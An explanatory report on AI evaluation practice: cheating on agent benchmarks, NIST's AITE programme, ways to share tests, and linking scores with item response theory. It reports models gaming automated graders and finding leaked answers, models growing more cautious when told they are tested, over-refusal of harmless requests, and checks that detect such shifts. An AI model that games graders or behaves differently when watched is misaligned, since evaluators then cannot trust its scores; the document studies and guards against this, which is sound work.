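A model that never saw the answers in training may still find them during the test. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched the logs of past tests at NIST's centre, then called CAISI, for cases of cheating, which they define as exploiting a gap between what a task is supposed to measure and how the testers built it. The definition includes cases where the model breaks no explicit rule, because the score is misleading either way.

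In "solution contamination", a model gets information that gives away the answer, for example from the internet. In "grader gaming", the model satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the intended task.

| Benchmark | Runs in which cheating produced a success (at least) |
|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking) | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 0.1% by finding the answer, 0.2% by gaming the scoring |
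| CVE-Bench, internal version (known software weaknesses) | 4.8% by gaming the scoring |

The cheating rates for Cybench and SWE-bench Verified are too small to matter much, but on CVE-Bench, nearly five percentage points of apparent success could decide whether a model crosses a threshold. Cheating also distorts comparisons, because a model that sticks to the intended task may score lower than an equally able one that cheats.

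Publishing a test makes answers easier to find. CAISI's *AI models can cheat on evaluations* cites work by Scale AI in which models' performance fell by about 15% when testers blocked a website that hosted many of the benchmarks. Keeping the questions secret does much less to prevent grader gaming, because the weakness is in the scoring. Someone has to read the transcripts to catch it, and an institution that doesn't share its test has to read them all itself.

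CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends using AI tools to flag suspicious runs for people to review. The tools worked better when they had the intended solutions, so benchmark developers should make solutions available to reviewers, but perhaps only on request. The centre also suggests publishing transcripts for a representative part of a test while holding back the rest. It learned from other testers' published transcripts that they ran SWE-bench Verified without internet access, while its own runs allowed it. The benchmark's documentation did not clearly specify which was right.

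### NIST's AI Technology Evaluation

NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which began in July 2026, tries to give many developers a common test without showing them the questions. The NIST division that runs the programme is separate from the centre that tests for national security risks.

The road map that NIST (2026) published on 24 July describes two ways for organisations to take part. A data provider submits an original dataset that others cannot get, along with a task to perform on it, and receives measurements of how well leading models do that task. A model provider submits a model and learns how it performs on a growing number of tasks and how it compares with other models on the same data and scoring.

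NIST runs the tests in a closed environment. Model providers do not get the test data, so they cannot train on it, and data providers do not have to run the models. NIST publishes each model's score and uncertainty on a leaderboard. According to its *AITE Overview*, NIST posts results for every submitted system and names the organisation that submitted it. A company therefore cannot submit five models and reveal only the one it likes, but the risk of a bad public score may discourage some from taking part.

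The first three tasks all involve images:

- In quantum science, a model judges whether a measurement of a quantum dot device, which traps single electrons, shows one dot, two or none. There are 641 images.
- In genomics, it looks at an image of a small region of the genome and decides whether software has identified the genetic variants there correctly. There are 10,000 trials.
- In public safety, it decides whether three frames from a video show an emergency or similar event. There are 3,000 trials.

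AITE does not yet test for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer. NIST's list of tasks doesn't support Kelley's description of the programme as focused on safety analysis. NIST hopes to expand AITE to hundreds of tests and make it secure enough for sensitive but unclassified data. That level of security might eventually suit a chemistry or biology proxy, but not the NSA's hacking benchmark, which is classified.

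In August 2026, NIST's *AITE Test Results* listed only one model, an unnamed example. Its average error rate on the genomics task was 56%, where flipping a coin would give 50%. Its mean squared error on the quantum task was 0.27 (lower is better), while a program that ignored the images and gave all three answers equal probability would have an error of no more than 0.22. The example model therefore did worse than uninformed guessing on both tasks, which leaves plenty of room for better models to improve.

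NIST's *FAQs* warn that results on so few tasks may not carry over to new ones, so for now the programme is more useful as a trial of the arrangement. NIST will accept very few additional tests and models in the programme's first phase, while it works out how to handle outside material.

### Four ways to share a test

Institutions that want comparable results could publish the whole test, publish a sample, have developers send their models to a sealed test, or each write new questions to a common specification.

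| Arrangement | Risk of leakage | Checking by outsiders | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish everything | Very high | Anyone can check every item | Replacing the test once models have trained on it |
| Publish a sample, hold back the rest | Low if few hold the private part | Anyone can check the sample | Writing enough questions for both parts |
| Send the model to the test | Low, since one body keeps the items | Limited to reviewers that body lets in | Secure computers and the developer's trust |
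| Write fresh items to a common specification | A leak spoils only one institution's set | Anyone can check the specification, few can check the items | A new set for every institution |

Publishing everything makes most sense for testing ordinary abilities and for practising a joint protocol, as the International Network did with school mathematics. Publishing weapons-related questions also creates the hazard that proxies are meant to avoid.

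A published sample can reveal a lot about the rest of the test if the testing body picks it at random. If Epoch had drawn 12 problems at random from its original 350, the chance that none contained an error would have been well under 1%. Experts who checked all 12 would probably have realised that something was wrong. A sample that small is much worse at revealing a low error rate. If only 5% of the problems had been faulty, more than half of such samples would have contained no errors. Testing bodies also lose this benefit if they publish hand-picked examples of their best questions.

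Comparing scores on the published and private parts of a test can also reveal contamination. Suppose a model scores 60% on 300 published questions and 50% on 300 private ones of equal difficulty. The gap is about 2.5 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, and the private score is more reliable.

Sending the model to the tester keeps the questions private but exposes the model to theft. Anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, can run it without the developer's permission. Weapons testers often want an unreleased model with its safeguards removed, and losing one of these would be especially damaging. NIST treats models submitted to AITE as controlled unclassified information, a government category with rules for handling sensitive material, but a developer would still want to know whether NIST's computers could withstand an attack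 by a foreign intelligence service.

If the model stays on the developer's computers, the testing body has to send the questions there and trust the developer not to keep them. Software might reduce the need for trust on both sides. In March 2026 NIST's centre agreed to work on this with OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds tools for computing across organisations without exposing their data. *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) says the methods could allow testing when the model, the data or the benchmark has to stay confidential, including for national security reasons. But the agreement covers research, and NIST has not announced a working system for weapons tests.

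If each institution writes new test questions, neither the questions nor the model has to move between institutions. This requires a precise specification, and AITE's quantum task gives an idea of how much can be public. In a two-page document published in May, NIST (2026) states what the model receives, how it must answer, how NIST determined the correct answers and how NIST calculates the score. NIST also reports that four experts independently inspected the labelled diagrams, but it keeps the test images hidden. NIST's draft TEVV-Athlon framework would be too loose for this purpose because it does not ask organisations to write equivalent questions.

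New questions are expensive: five sets the size of WMDP would cost over $1 million. Institutions' scores on different sets would also be harder to compare. Even if two 300-question sets were equally difficult on average, the same model could easily score up to eight points higher on one than on the other by chance.

An unclassified chemistry or biology test is probably best kept sealed at one institution that developers trust with their models. The institution could publish the specification and a random sample of questions, and pay two or three outside teams to review every question under a confidentiality agreement. This would provide much of the checking that sharing the questions with ten institutions could, with fewer chances of a leak. Scale already withholds DualChem's questions, so DualChem could move to this arrangement if Scale let outside teams review them. The institution should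 also replace some questions every year and compare scores on the old and new ones, because it may never learn of a leak otherwise.

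## Whether scores from different tests can be put on one scale

Institutions that write their own questions, or keep a classified test to themselves, avoid most of the risk of leaks, but officials still need to know whether 60% on one test is more alarming than 45% on another. Linking, which puts scores from different tests on one scale, could make that comparison possible without any institution sharing its questions. Nobody has settled how to do this for AI models. Keller, Steed and Bergman list comparing and combining the results of different evaluations among the field's open questions in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post for NIST's centre.

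### Item response theory

Educational testers developed item response theory to compare students who had sat exams of different difficulty, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains. AI testers treat models as the students and test questions as the items. The chance that a model answers an item correctly is:

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty, and *a* measures how sharply the item separates models. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. If the model's ability is one unit above the difficulty, the chance is 73% for an item with *a* = 1 and 88% for one with *a* = 2.

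On the log-odds scale, the formula simplifies to *a*(*θ* − *b*). Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure. The simple version of the model in NIST AI 800-3, described earlier, is the same formula with *a* fixed at 1.

The chances the formula gives depend only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding five to every ability and every difficulty would not change them. Two laboratories that fit the formula separately will therefore get scales with different zero points and usually different units, like Celsius and Fahrenheit. Linking the scales means finding how to convert scores from one to the other.

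### Common items and common models

One way to put two tests on the same scale is to include some of the same questions in both. These shared questions are called anchors, and the rest of each test can differ. An anchor is useful only if it is equally hard in both tests. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) checks this for translated benchmarks. It uses the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranking changes least between languages as anchors, aligns the scales with them, and then looks for other questions that became unexpectedly harder or easier in translation. Testers could run a similar check on older and newer models to catch a leaked anchor, which would suddenly become easier than the questions around it.

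The other way is to give both tests to the same models. The institutions then share no questions, which makes this the obvious choice for a secret test. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) uses this method to link parts of a benchmark, and notes that it suits language models better than people, who can rarely answer every question. The institutions must run exactly the same version of each model, with the same safeguards and a similar effort at elicitation.

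### An invented link

Suppose three models take an open test and a restricted one, with these invented results:

| Model | Open test | Restricted test | Open, log-odds | Restricted, log-odds | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 20% | −0.4 | −1.4 | 1.0 |
| B | 60% | 36% | 0.4 | −0.6 | 1.0 |
| C | 80% | 60% | 1.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

The gap between the tests is 20 points for two of the models and 24 for the third, but on the log-odds scale it is about 0.98 for all three. If the agency that runs the restricted test acts at a score of 50%, where the log-odds are zero, the matching score on the open test is about 73%, where the log-odds are 0.98. A foreign institute that has never seen the restricted test could use 73% on the open test as a roughly equivalent threshold.

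Linking tests by a constant shift treats each test as one large item with the same slope *a*, but real tests can differ in slope as well as difficulty. Epoch AI rates two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, as equally difficult on its scale. A model needs to gain about 35 points of ability to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. A constant shift cannot link two tests like these, so testers would have to estimate the slope too.

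The invented models also line up far too neatly. If the differences had been 0.68, 0.98 and 1.28, the average would be unchanged, but a new model might cross the restricted line at quite another open score. The 95% margin for a new model, in log-odds, is roughly:

*t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*n*)

*s* is the standard deviation of the differences (0.3 here), *n* is the number of models, and *t* is a multiplier that is larger for small samples (4.3 for three models, about 2 for thirty). With three models, the open score that matches the threshold could be anywhere from 38% to 92%, which is too wide a range to be useful. With thirty models and the same *s*, the range is 59% to 83%.

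Using three hundred models would barely narrow the band further, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from how far individual models depart from the average. Officials could still use a band of that width for screening. A model that scores below 59% on the open test is probably below the threshold on the restricted test, and one that scores above 83% is probably above it, so officials could ask for the restricted test only when a score falls in between.

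### The Rosetta Stone paper and the Epoch Capabilities Index

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, is the best-known attempt to link AI benchmarks. It uses 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, since nobody runs every model on every test. It leaves out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks because such models do little to connect the tests.

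They applied the formula above to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. They estimated an ability for each model and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark, choosing the values that brought the predicted scores closest to the actual scores. To fix the scale, they gave one older benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

The method did fairly well where it had enough data. It explained 71% of the variation between models on average on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. It was less reliable for the newest and hardest benchmarks. Ho and colleagues think they overestimated the difficulty of these benchmarks because few models had scored well on them. A classified test that nearly every current model fails would cause the same problem.

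The Epoch Capabilities Index applies this approach to data that Epoch AI keeps updating. The current version sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and gives every other model a 90% interval for its position relative to those two. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included, because scores near 0% or 100% provide little information about ability. Epoch AI also converts an index value back into an expected score on each benchmark. An official would need the same step to estimate a model's score on a closed test from its result on an open one.

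For simplicity, Ho and colleagues assume that one number can describe a model's ability, though they acknowledge that this is false. In their data, several Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, the programming test discussed earlier, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models tended to do the reverse. These errors are tolerable for tracking progress over several years, but much less so for deciding whether a particular model has crossed a threshold.

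Scores are also hard to put on one scale when few results connect the tests. In its report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic (2026) distinguishes its internal version of the index from Epoch's public one. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an unofficial summary, the internal version covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, but so few results connect these benchmarks to the public ones that the two sets of index scores are not directly comparable. If the summary is right, even a company with easy access to its own models could not firmly link its private tests to public ones. An agency with a classified test would probably have fewer models to work with.

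### Public and private tests at NIST's centre

The published work closest to putting an open and a classified test on one scale appears to be CAISI's (2026) evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI used item response theory to analyse the results of 35 models across 16 benchmarks, with the discrimination parameter *a* fixed at 1. Some of the benchmarks were non-public, but CAISI did not describe any as classified.

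The model looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, but on the centre's suite it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The centre had committed to its suite in advance, so it did not pick tests on which the model did badly. DeepSeek may have trained the model to do well on the tests it reported, or reported tests that suited the model. The two sets of tests may also require different skills.

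Ho and colleagues looked for a general pattern of this kind by comparing benchmarks that leading developers report with those they do not. Models came out only 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, which equals two to three months of progress at the team's estimated rate. The difference was not statistically significant. DeepSeek's gap may therefore be unusual, or too specific to show up in an average over many developers.

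CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) contains enough figures to try a small link between scores on a public test and a private one. (It is dated 8 July, so the reported halt on such assessments had at least one exception.) In PortBench, which the centre built and keeps private, models rewrite programs in another programming language.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) | Difference in log-odds |
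|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 89.6% | 80.1% | 0.76 |
| Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 60.7% | 1.48 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 78.0% | 0.18 |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3% | 41.7% | 1.45 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6% | 43.8% | 1.27 |

PortBench is harder by about one unit on average, much as in the invented example. But the differences have a standard deviation of 0.55, nearly twice the 0.3 assumed there. The centre's published standard errors account for only a small part of this spread. By the formula above, a model that scores 50% on PortBench could score from 34% to 94% on SWE-bench Verified. Opus 4.8 beats GPT-5.5 by six points on the public test but loses by 17 on the private one, and no conversion between two single scores can reproduce that reversal.

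This comparison is a hard case because it includes only five models, PortBench gives partial credit, and SWE-bench Verified has the faults and leaked answers described earlier. A sounder public test might do better. Still, both benchmarks are supposed to measure software engineering, and an open chemistry test might easily differ from a classified one as much as these two do from each other.

### One ability or several

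The centre fitted one scale for overall capability and another for hacking. GLM-5.2 was similar to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, on the overall scale, but to Opus 4.6, from February 2026, on the hacking scale. Using the overall scale to estimate its hacking ability would have produced a slight underestimate.

Tests of safe behaviour differ much more clearly in what they measure. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study with two senior authors from the UK AI Security Institute, tested up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. A single factor explained 47% of the variation between models' abilities, and three factors, which the researchers labelled refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. Models that refused more of the harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless requests that looked dangerous, so a change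 that raised a model's score on one benchmark could lower its score on another.

Even results from a single benchmark can be hard to put on one scale. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) analysed the results of 81 models on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, including some about chemical and biological weapons, cybercrime and copyright. They hid a fifth of the responses and tried to predict them from the rest. When they assumed that each model had a single underlying ability, their lowest error was 0.322 on a standard measure. The error fell to 0.258 when they allowed separate abilities for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer context, and copyright.

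Neither study measured weapons knowledge, so they do not settle whether biology and chemistry need separate scales, but their results make it risky to assume that one scale is enough. Agencies should start with a separate link for each hazard and merge two links only if the combined link predicts new models' scores just as well.

Measuring more abilities requires more data. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* calibrated its questions on roughly 3,500 to 4,700 models, many more than a security agency could put through a classified test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used fewer models, split them into two halves, and fitted each half separately. The 25 AdvBench questions that separated models most sharply in the first half kept only 28% of their apparent sharpness in the second. Adding statistical assumptions that pull extreme estimates towards ordinary values raised this to 68%.

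An agency can avoid some of this instability by linking whole tests, because it then has to estimate only a shift and a slope instead of the properties of several hundred questions. However, it cannot see which questions favour one developer's models.

### Training and refusals

A link holds only while the relationship between models' scores on the two tests stays the same. Suppose a developer trains model A from the invented example on questions in the open test's format, and its open score rises from 40% to 60%. The link now predicts 36% on the restricted test, but the model still gets 20%. The error is mild because the model stays below the line, and a worried official could ask for the restricted test.

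Refusals can cause a worse error. If model C refuses a fifth of the open questions, regardless of their difficulty, its score falls from 80% to 64% even though its ability has not changed. The link then predicts 40% on the restricted test, below the 50% line, when the model would score 60% if it answered every question. Testers can reduce the problem by using models without safeguards, but for its July assessment the centre had switched off only the system-level safeguards on the American models it used for comparison. The refusals that developers had trained into the models were still active.

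Models that change their behaviour under test are harder to deal with. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. Applying this instruction to every question changed a model's estimated ability by a median of 1.69 units, more than the difference between the two invented tests.

The team also tried to detect the change. One check looks for answers that do not fit the model's estimated ability, such as failures on easy questions alongside successes on hard ones. When set to wrongly flag 10% of normal models, it caught at least 80% of runs in which a model became cautious on only some questions, but 35% of runs in which it became cautious throughout. Comparing a model with its own earlier results caught 84% of the runs with caution throughout. But an unreleased model may have no earlier results, and the researchers warn that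 a model trained to hide its behaviour could be harder to catch than one merely given an instruction.

### What agencies would have to release

To link a classified test to an open one, an agency could run both on a few dozen released models, with several close to its threshold. It could do this before any unreleased model arrived, so the work would not use up the 30 days that the government gets under Executive Order 14409. Outsiders would need four things from it:

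| What the agency releases | What others would use it for | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The exact model versions, and the safeguards and effort used on both tests | Repeating the open test on the same models | Little, if the models are public |
| Each model's classified score, or just the shift, slope and spread | Converting open scores into classified ones | Roughly how hard the classified test is |
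| How well the link predicted models left out of the calculation | Judging whether to trust it | Little |
| The date of any change to the classified test | Knowing when the link has expired | That the agency has updated its test |

The tasks, answers and transcripts could all stay secret. Publishing only total scores, though, would probably leave out something useful. *AI Measurement Science*, a Stanford textbook, explains that under the Rasch model, the version of item response theory in which every item has the same *a*, a model's total score contains all the information that the test provides about its ability. However, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues rejected equal values of *a* on all eight of their benchmarks. A cleared reviewer could examine the results for individual tasks and report whether any of them distorted the link.

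The agency should not publish both its threshold and the link, because a developer could then work out the matching open score and train a model to stay under it. The link alone is less sensitive, though outsiders could slowly narrow down the threshold if they also learned which models the agency had designated.

Both sides also have to know that they tested the same model. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared answers to 500 chosen questions with answers they had collected earlier, and correctly identified 13 of 14 models behind online services. The agency and an outside institute could run a similar comparison on the open test.

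The executive order does not require the NSA to release any of this. Chemistry and biology may be easier to start with, because the 2024 memorandum already assigns unclassified tests to Commerce and classified ones to DOE. The two departments could calculate a link privately, use it to predict DOE's results for ten models not used in the calculation, and publish only the size of the errors. Large errors would be worth publishing too, because officials would then know not to use an open chemistry score in place of the classified one.
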